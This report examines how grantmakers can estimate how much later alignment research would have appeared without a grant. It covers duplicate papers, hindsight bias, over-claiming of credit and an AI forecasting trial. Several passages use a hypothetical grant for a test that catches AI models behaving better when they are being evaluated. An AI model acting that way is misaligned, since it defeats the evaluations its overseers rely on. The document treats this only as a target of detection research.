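| Project already under way before the application | 12 of 14 |
| Project not yet under way | 2 of 14 |
| Had looked for other funding before applying | 10 of 13 |
| Had not looked for other funding | 4 of 15 |

A grantmaker can check both facts in an application. Timaeus had also applied to two other funders, so it resembles the near winners who usually carried on. This supports Richardson's view that Timaeus's later funding would probably have come anyway. But the comparison is loose, because all 14 surviving ATP projects used some private money, which could include the company's own, and a new alignment team seldom has money of its own.

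Refused projects also differ from funded ones in quality. Feldman and Kelley, in *Leveraging Research and Development*, surveyed companies that had applied to ATP in 1998 and found that proposals the experts rated higher were more likely to win. A class that includes every refused project will therefore contain more weak proposals, which other teams and funders would have been less keen to take up, so it will probably make the delay for a funded project look too long. GAO reduced this problem by choosing near winners, but acknowledged that a high rating from ATP may have helped some of them raise money elsewhere. A team whose funder had run out of money would not have had that help.

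Like the SBIR surveys, GAO's follow-up covered the applicants but not their competitors. An alignment funder could record both. For every proposal it nearly funded, it would need the planned completion date, the date the applicants or anyone else published an equivalent result, and the date it last checked.

### Fixed defaults

In 2001 a committee of the National Research Council reviewed two decades of research on fossil fuels and energy efficiency at the US Department of Energy. For its 39 case studies, it assumed that each technology would have reached the market five years later without the department. The National Academies' *Framework for the Study* gives the example of a technology that arrived in 1992 and, under this rule, would otherwise have arrived in 1997.

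The committee chose five years because it wanted a uniform and conservative standard, and because it reasoned that companies would at some point have introduced something comparable where a technology was profitable. It didn't derive the number from past delays. It warned that the department's research might have brought a technology forward by more than five years or led more people to use it in the end. Some true delays were presumably close to zero. The committee judged that the department had made an influential or dominant contribution to only nine of the 22 energy technologies it listed as the most important since 1978.

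A fixed default stops evaluators from choosing a long delay for the projects they like. But if the delay D is the same for every project, ranking projects by V = b × D depends entirely on b. A method that three other teams were about to publish would get the same five years as one that nobody else was working on. Five years is also cautious only where replacements usually take longer. Mansfield's executives estimated some delays at nine years, but in alignment similar papers can appear within weeks of each other.

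The National Research Council's *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy* (2007), a later report on the same department's research, treats the alternative as something to investigate. It asks whether some other body would have undertaken the project, or an equivalent with some of the same benefits. Investigating the alternative is the better approach for alignment grants, with a default kept for cases where nobody knows anything about the rivals.

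### Near-simultaneous results in alignment

Similar work in alignment has also appeared at almost the same time. On 15 September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and four colleagues released *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* 19 days later, on 4 October. Both teams used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Both found that these features were easier to interpret than the model's individual neurons.

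The two teams drew on the same earlier work. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022, described how a network can store more features than it has neurons. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on using sparse autoencoders to separate such features. Sharkey became one of Cunningham's co-authors. He and Braun also went to work at Apollo Research, so the interim report is probably the work that Tristan Hume credited with contributing to Anthropic's research.

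If Cunningham's team had never existed, Anthropic would probably still have published in October, and the delay would have been about three weeks. This 19-day gap can show that either team was replaceable, but not that the interim report they both drew on was, because both teams could have been slower without it. The gap is even less informative about a world without any philanthropic funding.

Cunningham's team studied multi-layer language models, while Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* analysed a one-layer model in much greater detail. A funder that required a demonstration on a multi-layer model could not count Anthropic's paper as the replacement and would have to look for a later one.

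The dates are harder to interpret for activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activity while it runs. Alexander Turner and colleagues described their version in a forum post on 13 May 2023 and in a paper, *Activation Addition*, on 20 August. Kenneth Li and colleagues released *Inference-Time Intervention*, which used a similar technique to make models answer more truthfully, on 6 June. Turner's team was 24 days ahead if the forum post counts as publication, but 75 days behind if only papers count.

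Two more papers followed that year, *Representation Engineering* by Andy Zou and colleagues on 2 October and *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* by Nina Rimsky and colleagues on 9 December. Three papers in the roughly seven months after Turner's post would imply a mean delay of only 2.3 months. But Turner co-wrote Rimsky's paper, and Zou's team had months to read the earlier work. If only Li's paper counts as independent, the same calculation gives about seven months. Even Li's and Turner's teams could both have drawn on a May 2022 paper in which Nishant Subramani and colleagues showed that vectors could steer a language model towards chosen sentences.

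Citations are only a partial guide to independence, because a team may cite a paper it found after finishing its own experiments. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes how such citations distort the disruption index, a common measure of whether a paper displaced earlier work. When one simultaneous paper cites another, the index can hide that they made the same breakthrough. Dated code, drafts and experiment logs are better evidence of independence.

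### Duplicates that nobody sees

Neither 2.3 nor seven months is a good estimate for alignment in general, because these cases are known for having appeared close together. A result that nobody else reached for years would not have been on the list.

People can make the opposite error with results that seem to have had no rival. Once a paper is out, a team that was six months from the same result will often drop the project or turn it into something else, so the duplicate never appears and the published result looks irreplaceable. Merton saw a related gap in the historical record, which normally includes the scientists who made a discovery but not how many others had been working on it.

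We can learn little about the true delay from the observed gaps between duplicate papers. Suppose that every rival who is within two months of finishing publishes anyway, and every other rival gives up. If the true mean delay is 42.5 months, about 5% of results will have a visible duplicate, and the average gap between the two papers will be about one month. If the true mean delay is six months, about 28% of results will have a duplicate, but the average gap will still be about one month. The share of results with a duplicate therefore distinguishes the two cases much better than the average gap does.

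A funder who wants a rate of duplication should start with a complete list, such as every alignment method that a company adopted in a given year, and check each one for a close duplicate. A list of famous coincidences can't provide that rate. Software can help find duplicates. *Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) describes an algorithm for finding simultaneous discoveries, which identified 10,927 pairs of biomedical papers that other authors frequently cite side by side. But the algorithm misses papers with few citations, so it can't supply the complete list.

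The Protein Data Bank partly solves the problem of abandoned work. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that Hill and Stein analysed more than 1,600 races and could assess a beaten team's experimental results even if the team never published a paper. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that losing teams received only 21% fewer citations, so finished work is usually still worth publishing. But the database doesn't include projects that teams dropped halfway, and alignment has no such database. Grant applications and progress reports are the nearest substitute. A funder could also ask other groups, soon after a paper comes out, what they stopped working on because of it and when they had expected to finish.

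### Adjusting for the project

After choosing a class, the respondent should look for facts that would have changed the replacement rate, and check whether they made a difference within the class. Suppose the invented funder finds that another group was already at work on seven of its 20 refused problems. Others solved five of these seven in 85 project-months, and three of the remaining 13 in 255 project-months. The mean delay is 17 months where there was an active rival and 85 months where there was none. (Treating all 20 as one class hid this difference and made the average too short. Weighted by the number of projects, the two means average 61 months rather than 42.5.)

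The test for models that behave better under evaluation had an active rival, the university group, so the natural starting point is the mean of 17 months and median of 12 for results with an active rival. But those figures come from only five replacements, so a cautious respondent might move the estimate about halfway back towards the figures for the whole class, to a mean of 27 months and a median of 19.

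Specific evidence can then outweigh the reference class. If the university group can show a draft with most of the experiments finished, its own expected date is better evidence than an average over 20 other projects. If the group is only known to have been "interested in the area", the estimate should stay close to 19 months. The respondent should write down the starting figure and the reason for each change, so that others can see how much of the answer came from past cases and how much from judgement about this one.

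## How knowing the outcome changes the answer

Funders usually ask about delay after a team has published its method and companies have begun to use it. By then the respondent knows that the method worked and who produced it. This knowledge can change the answer even if the respondent has no reason to flatter anybody and remembers the facts about rivals and funders correctly.

The best-documented effect is hindsight bias. Once people know an outcome, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Roese and Vohs (2012) describe this as an inability to recapture the uncertainty felt beforehand. They counted more than 800 scholarly papers featuring the bias, on subjects from labour disputes to medical diagnoses.

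### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff isolated the effect in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal later reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave students at two Israeli universities a short passage about an unfamiliar event and asked them to estimate the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the passage, while others also read a final sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as what had happened. Fischhoff assigned the versions at random, so most of the students who were given an outcome were given a false one.

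For the war, the average answers from one group of 100 students were:

| Outcome | Probability from students told no outcome | Probability from students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, with four different events. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they believed it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds.

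In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. The average rise was still 9.2 points. In a third, he asked students who knew the outcome to guess how students who didn't know it had answered, and the rise was 8.7 points. The third experiment matters for grantmakers, who often have to reconstruct what other funders thought of a proposal years earlier.

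These numbers are less certain than the general finding. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of repeated studies, lists three attempts to reproduce Fischhoff's results. One succeeded, with 890 participants and a fairly large effect of 0.6 standard deviations. The other two failed, and one of those teams concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. Hundreds of other papers make it likely that hindsight bias is real, but its size may not always be 10.8 points.

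### When a method looks inevitable

Hindsight bias would make an alignment method that has become standard seem bound to have been found, so respondents would give too short a delay. For example, Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* set out three possible strategies: building models that don't store more features than they have neurons, untangling the features afterwards, as sparse autoencoders do, or combining the two. A researcher at the time couldn't have known which would work, though sparse autoencoders can now look like the obvious next step.

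A rough calculation shows how much hindsight could matter. For the hypothetical test that catches models behaving better under evaluation, the adjusted reference class gave a median delay of 19 months. If the replacement rate is constant, there was a 36% chance that somebody else would have published the test within a year. If hindsight doubles the odds, as it did on average for Fischhoff's students, that chance rises to 53% and the median delay falls to 11 months.

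The calculation applies Fischhoff's result to a different kind of judgment. His students judged an outcome that they thought had happened, while the respondent is judging whether another team would have published the test, which didn't happen. The bias carries over only if knowing that somebody found the test makes the respondent think that anybody would have, and so give too short a delay. Knowing this could also make the respondent think that this team was always going to be the one to find it. Fischhoff suggests that people who know the outcome may find it hard to imagine other outcomes, and a respondent who can't imagine another team succeeding will give too long a delay. The first error seems more likely for a method that half the field now uses, and the second for one that people still associate with its inventors.

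### When the alternatives become vivid

An interviewer might correct for hindsight by asking the respondent to imagine in detail how things could have gone differently, but this can push the answer too far the other way. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, first published in 2001, Tetlock and Lebow (2017) studied how professional observers of world politics reason about history. Some of these experts considered the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended peacefully. When they broke the possible violent endings down into more specific ones and thought about each, they gave those endings a higher total probability. Sometimes their probabilities for the peaceful ending and all the alternatives added up to more than 100%.

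This is probably because "some other ending" brings little to mind, while each specific story seems plausible once somebody has told it. People give each story some probability but forget to subtract the same amount from the rest.

In a delay interview, the estimate can depend on which stories the respondent is asked to tell. Suppose the interviewer asks which groups might have produced the test, and the respondent describes the university group, two AI companies and a talented student. The respondent puts the chance of a replacement within a year at 55%, which implies a median delay of 10 months. Another interviewer asks the same respondent what might have stopped those groups. The respondent describes a lost grant, a change of priorities and an experiment that nobody thought worth running, and puts the chance of no replacement within a year at 75%, which implies a median delay of 29 months.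 The two probabilities add up to 130%, although only one of the two events can happen.

Dividing both by 1.3 gives a 42% chance of a replacement and a median of 15 months. This correction is sensible if both interviews inflated the answer by the same proportion, which nobody can check. It is better to prevent some of the inflation. For instance, in item 3 of the model questionnaire, respondents give dates before they name the groups they have in mind, and the form should keep that order.

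### What the respondent already believed

Experts also differ in how willing they are to accept that history nearly went another way. Tetlock and Lebow found that experts were more likely to reject such "close calls" if they were strongly committed to a general theory of world politics and preferred settled explanations. These experts rejected the close calls that threatened an outcome their theory had already explained. Tetlock had reported a similar pattern in 1998, but also found that experts whose predictions had failed readily believed in close calls that made them almost right.

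In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock gives Nathan Labenz an example from the mid-1980s, when neither American liberals nor conservatives expected Gorbachev's reforms to go as far as they did. Afterwards, conservatives credited Reagan's policies, and liberals said that the Soviet economy was collapsing anyway. Both were making a claim about what would have happened if Reagan had lost the 1980 election, but they stated it as a fact about what had happened.

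"The grant made this possible" and "this was coming anyway" are both claims about what would have happened without the grant. Someone who thinks cheap computing drives alignment research will probably find it harder to believe that a method nearly failed to appear than someone who thinks a few unusual people drive it, even if both have the same evidence.

A funder therefore can't fix these errors by multiplying every answer by the same number. Doubling all the delays might help if respondents had answered quickly about methods that everybody now uses, but it would make the estimates worse if the interviewer had spent an hour discussing everything that could have held the rivals back. Tetlock had a similar problem when he trained forecasters. Pushing overconfident people to be less confident made them underconfident, so his team taught them to watch for both errors.

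### Why successes are different

Hindsight bias distorts the answer about a particular project. Selection is a separate problem, because funders mostly ask about delay when a project has succeeded. Successful projects differ from the rest, so even perfectly accurate answers about them may not apply to other projects.

Suppose half of a funder's projects tackle easy problems and half tackle hard ones. On an easy problem, the funded team succeeds 60% of the time, and other people would take another 12 months on average. On a hard problem, the team succeeds 10% of the time, and others would take another 96 months. Six out of seven successes will be on easy problems. The average delay is 24 months for the successes but would be 54 months across all the projects. The 24 months is correct for the projects that succeeded, so lengthening it to correct for hindsight would introduce an error.

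Selection can also work the other way. If teams succeed mainly because they have a rare skill, successful projects will be the ones that rivals would have found hardest to copy, and the delay without them would have been longer than average.

Fischhoff could separate hindsight from justified learning because he chose at random which outcome to report. A funder who hears a short delay estimate for a successful project can't tell how much hindsight shortened it and how much the respondent had correctly learned that the problem was easier than it had looked. Fischhoff acknowledges that a judge who has seen several similar wars may reasonably change his mind about the odds when he learns how another one ended, but he thinks much of what people take for the wisdom of hindsight isn't justified in this way.

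### Recording the estimate before the grant

The most direct remedy is to write down the estimate before anyone knows what the grant will produce. Asking people later what they had expected is a poor substitute. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events on the trips were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered their probabilities as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed hadn't. A grantmaker who says "I always thought another group would get there soon" may be making the same mistake.

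Before the grant, T(with) is also unknown, so the form needs to change slightly. The respondent should estimate when the result would arrive with the grant and without it, and the chance in each case that it never would. If the funder collects these estimates for every grant, including those that later fail, that also removes the selection problem.

An early estimate may be inaccurate. In Tetlock's studies, events that political experts gave an 85% chance happened about 65% to 70% of the time. The grantmaker may not know about a rival whose work comes to light a year later. A project's most useful result may also be one that nobody had thought of when the grant was made, in which case there is no early estimate.

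For these reasons a funder should keep the early estimate and add a second one after the result is out. The respondent should list the new facts that explain the difference, such as a rival's draft or a cancelled project. If the delay has shrunk from two years to six months and the only new fact is that the method worked, hindsight is a plausible explanation. (Some of the change may still be justified, since success is evidence that the problem was easy.)

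### An AI forecaster and 18 proposals

In the summer of 2026, a company tried its own AI forecasting tool on grants that donors had not yet decided on, using 18 public proposals for AI safety work that were still seeking money on 31 July. For each proposal, the tool estimated the chance of a particular outcome if the donor gave nothing, part of the request or all of it. The company called this "decision forecasting".

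For every outcome, an outside organisation or official had to take a publicly documented action by the end of 2028 that required substantial resources and relied on the project's new work. For Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for examining AI models, two leading AI companies or government safety institutes had to document using its tools in official evaluations. The forecaster made an average of 78 searches per proposal and didn't contact the applicants.

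| Applicant | Outcome by the end of 2028 | No grant | Partial grant | Full grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, a campaign group | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US back its statements | 39% | 54% | 70% |
| Transluce | Two AI companies or safety institutes document using its tools | 21% | 25% | 31% |
| Timaeus | Two unaffiliated safety groups use or extend its methods | 46% | 47% | 49% |

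"No grant" means only that this donor gives nothing; others may still fund the project. Donors tend to fund projects they expect to succeed, so a forecaster who learns that a project received money may raise their estimate of its chances for that reason alone. To avoid this mistake, the company compared different grant amounts for the same proposal, which is meant to isolate the effect of the money.

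The forecasts don't give delays directly. If the chance per month were constant from August 2026, a full grant would bring the median date forward by about three months for Timaeus, 24 for ControlAI and 31 for Transluce. Transluce's date moves more than ControlAI's, even though its probability rises by only 10 points compared with ControlAI's 31, because both of Transluce's median dates are far beyond 2028 and depend entirely on the assumption of a constant rate. To estimate delays properly, the forecaster would need to give probabilities for several dates.

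The outcomes also cover only the applicant's own work. If another group built equally good tools a month after Transluce, the forecasts would not show that those tools could have replaced Transluce's. The SBIR surveys had the same gap.

The trial showed that an AI system can produce specific, dated estimates for many proposals before anyone makes a decision, with written reasons people can inspect later, but it didn't show that the estimates are right. Nobody can confirm a "no" until the end of 2028, and even then each project will have received only one level of funding, so nobody will see what would have happened at the other two.

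Funding projects at random would test the average effect more fairly, but 18 projects are too few. Their forecasts average 33% with no grant and 47% with a full one. If donors fully funded nine projects chosen at random and gave the other nine nothing, they should see a difference of about 14 points, but chance alone would typically shift that difference by about 23 points.

The company also could not simply test the tool on old grants, because a forecaster that searches the web would find the results. Even without searching, a model may have learned about them in training.

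### Arguing for a short delay and a long one

Nobody recorded an early estimate for most past grants, so the funder has to improve the later one. Decades of research have found that warning people about hindsight bias does little, and in Fischhoff's second experiment even a direct instruction to ignore the outcome barely helped. Asking people to work through alternatives to what happened seems more promising. Tetlock and Lebow's experts changed their answers when they did this, although some of them overcorrected.

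The respondent should therefore argue for both answers. An interviewer could ask for three reasons why somebody else would have published the test within three months, then three reasons why nobody would have done so for three years, and only then ask for dates. Each side should get the same number of reasons, because a longer list would probably pull the answer toward its side. Tetlock and Lebow similarly recommend that historians weigh the intuitions they get from asking why an event happened against those they get from asking why the alternatives didn't.

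This should reduce the effect of a one-sided interview, but the two exaggerations may not cancel out. With enough respondents, the funder can measure part of the problem by asking half of them about the short delay first and the other half about the long one first. If the median answer is 10 months in the first group and 24 in the second, the order of the questions may be affecting the answers as much as anything the respondents know.

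### Working from dated documents

Documents written before the result came out can show what people expected at the time. A rival's grant proposal might include a date for its first experiments, and a company's roadmap might show whether it planned to build a similar test. For Timaeus, the 2023 application is better evidence of the team's other options than anything its members remember now, because they wrote it before they knew who would fund them.

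The date of a document matters because hindsight can bias what people write after an event. Meuer and Oeberst (2022) note that researchers have found hindsight bias even in Wikipedia articles. A company's blog post on how it came to adopt a method, or a grantee's final report, could easily have the same problem.

Choosing among old documents can bring the bias back. Fischhoff also asked his students to rate the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who thought the British had won gave it an average of 5.8, compared with 4.3 among those who didn't know the outcome and 4.1 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won. In the same way, someone who knows that sparse autoencoders worked may notice the early memos that mention them and pass over those about other approaches.

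A funder can guard against hindsight bias by collecting all the plans from a period instead of only the ones that mention the method. Suppose an AI company's roadmap for January 2025 lists ten safety tests, including one much like the grantee's, and the company finished four of them within two years. That completion rate suggests roughly a 40% chance that the company would have had its own version by January 2027. An employee who remembers only that the test was on the roadmap might put the chance at 90%.

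The funder could also copy Fischhoff's design and give the documents to a reader who doesn't know what happened. For a famous method, hardly anyone in the field would qualify, but a researcher from a neighbouring field might. The reader should see only papers and plans from before the grant, then estimate when each of several possible methods would first appear. If the reader puts the method three years away but people in the field say it was only months away, the funder should ask those people which document from the time supports their estimate.

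## Self-interest and credit among grantees, grantmakers and lab staff

Hindsight can distort anyone's answer, and most people who know enough about a grant to estimate its effect also have a stake in the answer. The grantee may want more money, the grantmaker chose the project, and lab staff work for a company that cares about its reputation. They also remember their own contributions better than anyone else's.

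The research on this mostly concerns credit rather than delay. When psychologists ask each member of a group what share of the work they did themselves, the answers usually add up to more than 100%, which psychologists call over-claiming.

### Shares that add up to more than 100%

In the classic study, from 1979, Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked married couples how much each partner contributed to household activities such as making breakfast and shopping. The couples' shares added up to 103% on average, according to Schroeder (2017), in *Who's Really Doing the Work?*

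Scientists over-claim credit too. *Authors overestimate their contribution to scientific work, demonstrating a strong bias* (Herz, Dan and colleagues, 2020) found that most authors overestimate their part in joint papers, whatever their position in the author list. Two other studies indicate by how much.

For *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*, Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) wrote to 484 authors of three- to six-author articles in organisational behaviour journals, and 197 replied. Some stated only their own share of the work. Others, whose articles the researchers had picked at random, first thought about what each co-author had done and then gave a share for everybody.

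Donner and Vincent-Lamarre (2025), in *Almost Always Unequal*, analysed 46,910 claims by 5,547 applicants for Canadian doctoral scholarships or postdoctoral fellowships. The application form asked for their share of the work on every publication.

| Author's place in the list | Caruso and colleagues: own share only | Caruso and colleagues: after considering co-authors | Donner and Vincent-Lamarre: three-author papers |
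|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 56% | 77% |
| Second | 38% | 33% | 41% |
| Third | 30% | 25% | 37% |
| Total | 128% | 114% | 155% |

The first two totals are rough and probably too low, because they mix papers of different sizes and leave out any fourth, fifth or sixth author. Caruso and colleagues used a different measure, each person's share multiplied by the number of authors, which averaged 140% in the first group and 123% in the second. Schroeder presents the 140% as the sum of the authors' shares, but Caruso and colleagues warn against comparing it with 100%, because first authors, who tend to do the most, were more likely to reply. The difference between the two groups is more reliable. After allowing for author order and the number of authors, they found that thinking about the other authors lowered a person's claim by about 4.5 percentage points.

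The Canadian applicants are the closer match for alignment grantees, because they were asking for money. Those who were first authors claimed 77% of the work, compared with 60% in the confidential survey. Ambition may explain part of the gap, but some of the higher claims may be true, because the applicants were at the start of their careers, when a first author often does most of the work while a supervisor advises. The form went only to the applicants, not to their co-authors, so the 155% combines claims about different papers.

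*Many hands make overlooked work* (Schroeder, Caruso and Epley, 2016) reports that over-claiming also grows with the size of the group. Its best evidence is an experiment with 339 visitors to a Chicago science museum. The researchers randomly assigned the visitors to teams of three or six, and each person squeezed a counting handgrip as many times as possible in a minute. Everyone then estimated their own percentage of the team's total. The estimates added up to 104% in teams of three and 114% in teams of six. In the teams of six whose members thought only about their own share, they added up to 123%. Every member answered, so these totals are not distorted by who chose to reply.

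Schroeder also gives much larger figures, which deserve less weight. She reports that the journal authors' claims rose from 205% in groups of three to 261% in groups of six. These seem to be first authors' shares multiplied by the number of authors. If so, a first author who did half of every paper would score 150% in a group of three and 300% in a group of six without exaggerating. In another experiment, people recalled large groups they had belonged to, and those who considered only themselves claimed 236%. They may have remembered projects in which they had done a lot.

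None of these studies collected estimates of how much later the work would have appeared without the person. Somebody can do 80% of a project that another team would have finished a week later, or contribute one small idea that nobody else would have had for years. People who exaggerate their share probably exaggerate the delay as well, but a funder can't work out from the percentages how many months to subtract from their estimates.

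### Memory and motive

People over-claim credit mainly because they like to look good and because they remember their own work more easily than other people's. The biochemist Daniel Herschlag illustrates the second reason in a comment on Herz and colleagues' article, *The individual and the team in collaborative science* (2020). He says he is fully aware of the time he spends cleaning up after a labmate, but less aware of the time a labmate spends cleaning up after him.

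Ross and Sicoly found that husbands and wives also overestimated their part in starting arguments and messing up the house, which suggests that people don't over-claim only to look good. To test the role of memory more directly, Caruso and colleagues asked 101 people in a Harvard dining hall to think of a group project and list either three or ten things they had contributed. Three were easy to think of and ten were hard. The researchers then multiplied the share each person claimed by the size of the group. By this measure, those who listed three contributions claimed 164% and those who listed ten claimed 135%. People who struggled to find a tenth example apparently concluded that they hadn't done so much.

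Incentives also affect how people report their contributions. Kinnl, Moeller and Walter (2023) had people work online in teams of two, then gave some of them an incentive to report their contribution truthfully and others an incentive to exaggerate it. Men and women overestimated equally in the first group, but men exaggerated more than women in the second.

A funder can't remove this bias by finding honest respondents, because people "think their reporting is accurate", as Schroeder told Medical Xpress (2016). A grantee remembers months of failed experiments, which make the result seem hard to reproduce, and never saw a rival's similar work. Both make the delay without the grantee's work seem longer.

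An interviewer can reduce the effect of memory by changing what the respondent thinks about first. Asking for two or three of the team's main achievements just before the question about delay is probably a mistake, given what happened in the dining hall. It is better to ask which earlier papers, software and advice the team relied on, and who provided them. (This list should cover what other people actually did. Asking the respondent to describe rivals who might have produced the method can make a replacement seem too likely, as in Tetlock and Lebow's experiments.)

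Schroeder and colleagues tested whether such a prompt works only because it reminds people that shares must add up to 100%. In a study of MBA students, some listed the other members of their study group without giving them percentages, and this also reduced over-claiming. The prompt may therefore also help when people estimate delays, which don't have to add up to a fixed total.

The prompt has a drawback. Among the journal authors who had considered their colleagues' work, those who claimed the most credit were the least interested in working with the same people again. A funder that asks a whole team to consider everyone's contributions may leave the hardest-working member feeling exploited.

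### What each respondent stands to gain

**Grantees.** If a funder values a grant at V = b × D, a grantee who doubles their estimate of the delay, D, doubles the grant's estimated value and strengthens the case for renewal. They can do this without lying, because when anything from four to twelve months seems defensible, a grantee who needs money next year has a reason to choose twelve.

Pride can also lead the same person to understate the effect of funding. The National Research Council warned that some firms in its SBIR surveys may not have wanted to admit how much a public programme had helped them, and may "attribute success exclusively to their own efforts". A founder who wants investors to see a determined team will say that it would have found the money elsewhere. The council concluded that it isn't clear which way such reports are biased, although it thought founders and lead researchers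 were often the best source available.

The direction of the bias probably depends on whether the question removes the grant or the team. In the invented example, a test for models that behave better under evaluation would have arrived four months later without the grant and 12 months later without the team. A proud grantee might say one month for the grant, because the team would have managed without it, and 24 for the team, because nobody else was as good. A grantee hoping for a renewal might say nine for the grant and 24 for the team. Pride and the hope of more money both lengthen the answer about the team, so that answer deserves more suspicion.

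The funder can weaken the financial motive by asking after it has decided whether to renew the grant, or by asking people who have since left the team. It can also choose someone with no say over future grants to collect the answers.

**Grantmakers.** A long delay shows that the grantmaker found a project that others had missed. A grantmaker is also what Schroeder calls an indirect contributor, someone who helps from the edge of a group, such as a manager or a coach. In one experiment, the shares that group members claimed added up to about 110% when all three did the work themselves, and 120% when one of the three was a manager. A grantmaker who introduced the team to other funders and commented on drafts will remember doing so, but the team may hardly have noticed.

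A colleague who had no part in the decision can be a better person to ask. Richardson, for instance, had no decision of his own to defend when he played down the effect of the Timaeus grant. He still had some interest in a favourable answer, since Manifund uses its record of past grants to raise money.

Grantmakers have the opposite interest in the projects they turned down, because they would rather believe that a rejected team found money elsewhere and lost little time. A funder can check for this bias by asking each grantmaker about both kinds of project. If the grantmaker says that every funded team would have waited a year without its grant, but that the rejected teams supposedly found other money within weeks, either the grantmaker chose remarkably well or the answers are self-serving. The funder can look up what happened to the rejected teams.

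An engineer at a lab who reads a paper in March and has an idea in June may not connect the two, especially after spending three months making the idea work. Lab staff also see their own company's contribution much more easily than the outside team's. They remember rewriting the code and running the method on a large model, but they didn't see the two years the outside team spent on approaches that failed.

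Lab staff also have reasons to discount the outside work deliberately. A team inside the company may want credit for the method when managers decide on promotions, and the company may prefer customers to think that it developed its safety measures itself. But they have reasons to give generous credit too. The outside researchers may be friends, former colleagues or people the company hopes to hire, and praising independent research makes a company look open. Tristan Hume was explaining why he had just recommended a grant to Apollo when he wrote that earlier work by two of its people had contributed to Anthropic's research. The remark may be accurate, but he had more reason to make it then than he would have in an internal memo.

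Asking several employees with different stakes helps. Somebody who worked on the company's competing approach will remember how far it had got, and somebody who only installed the method has little reason to care where it came from. An email or commit message from the week the work began that links to the outside paper is better evidence than either person's account.

### When the benefit is counterfactual and the harm inevitable

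Some alignment methods also make AI products more useful. A method that gets a model to follow instructions may prevent dangerous behaviour, but it may also help the company to sell the model and raise money for a more powerful one. People who worry about the pace of AI development count this as a harm. (The dispute over RLHF, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, turns partly on this point.)

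A researcher who developed a method with both safety and commercial uses may say that without the team, the safety benefit would have come two years later, but the company would have found the commercial use almost immediately. Each claim may sound reasonable on its own, but together they let the researcher take credit for the method's good effects while avoiding responsibility for the bad ones.

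Suppose the method does 10 units of good and 8 units of harm each month companies use it. If a single replacement would have brought both effects, the delay must be the same for both. The table compares consistent answers with mixed ones.

| Answer | Delay to the benefit | Delay to the harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's mixed answer | 24 months | 2 months | 224 |
| Consistent long delay | 24 months | 24 months | 48 |
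| Consistent short delay | 2 months | 2 months | 4 |
| Critic's mixed answer | 2 months | 24 months | −172 |

The two consistent answers differ by a factor of 12, but both are positive. The mixed answers are far outside that range, on opposite sides. If the method did 12 units of harm a month, a consistent respondent would have to accept that a longer delay makes the grant worse.

The two delays can differ. A company might have found a cheaper way to make its products follow instructions after two months. If that method did nothing to prevent dangerous behaviour, and the safety benefit would have taken two years to arrive, the researcher's answer would be right. But the researcher should have to describe the cheaper method and explain why the company would have found it instead of the safer one.

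An interviewer can bring this out with a single question about the method's absence: *Suppose that nobody on the team had worked on this method. What would people have used instead, and when would they have started? What effect would that replacement have had on safety, and on the company's products?* The respondent describes one alternative history before working out either effect. The interviewer should ask critics of the method the same question in the same words.

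### Why delays need not add up

If several people state their shares of the work and the total exceeds 100%, somebody has over-claimed. A funder can't check their estimates of delay this way, because the true delays don't have to add up to any fixed total.

Suppose two funders pay for a project, and the result would have come 18 months later if neither had. As with separate teams, the funders' answers depend on whether one can replace the other. Both can truthfully answer "zero" if either grant alone would have been enough, or "18 months" if the project needed both.

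Some people divide the gain with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. They credit each funder with the time gained when it joins the project, averaged over every order in which the funders could join one at a time. If either funder is enough, the first to join brings all 18 months. If the project needs both, the second does. Each funder comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 9 months in both cases.

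| What the money does | Loss without A | Loss without B | Shapley value, A | Shapley value, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either funder is enough | 0 months | 0 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| The project needs both | 18 months | 18 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| A alone gains 12 months, B alone gains none | 18 months | 6 months | 15 months | 3 months |

The Shapley value splits a known gain so that the shares add up to the whole and funders in the same position get the same amount. Two philanthropies can use it to divide the credit in their annual reports, or to agree on how to split the cost of a similar project.

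The Shapley value doesn't measure how much later the result would have come if one funder had stayed out. It is 9 months in both of the first two cases, and that is the wrong delay in each. A funder deciding whether to renew its half of the money needs to know whether withdrawing would delay the result by 18 months or not at all, and the Shapley value is the same either way.

The "zero" in the first row assumes that the other funder stays. If both funders learn that their money makes no difference, both may leave, and the project loses 18 months. This is a version of the "funder chicken" that Manifund complains about. When several funders are reconsidering at once, each should also ask what would happen if they all withdrew.

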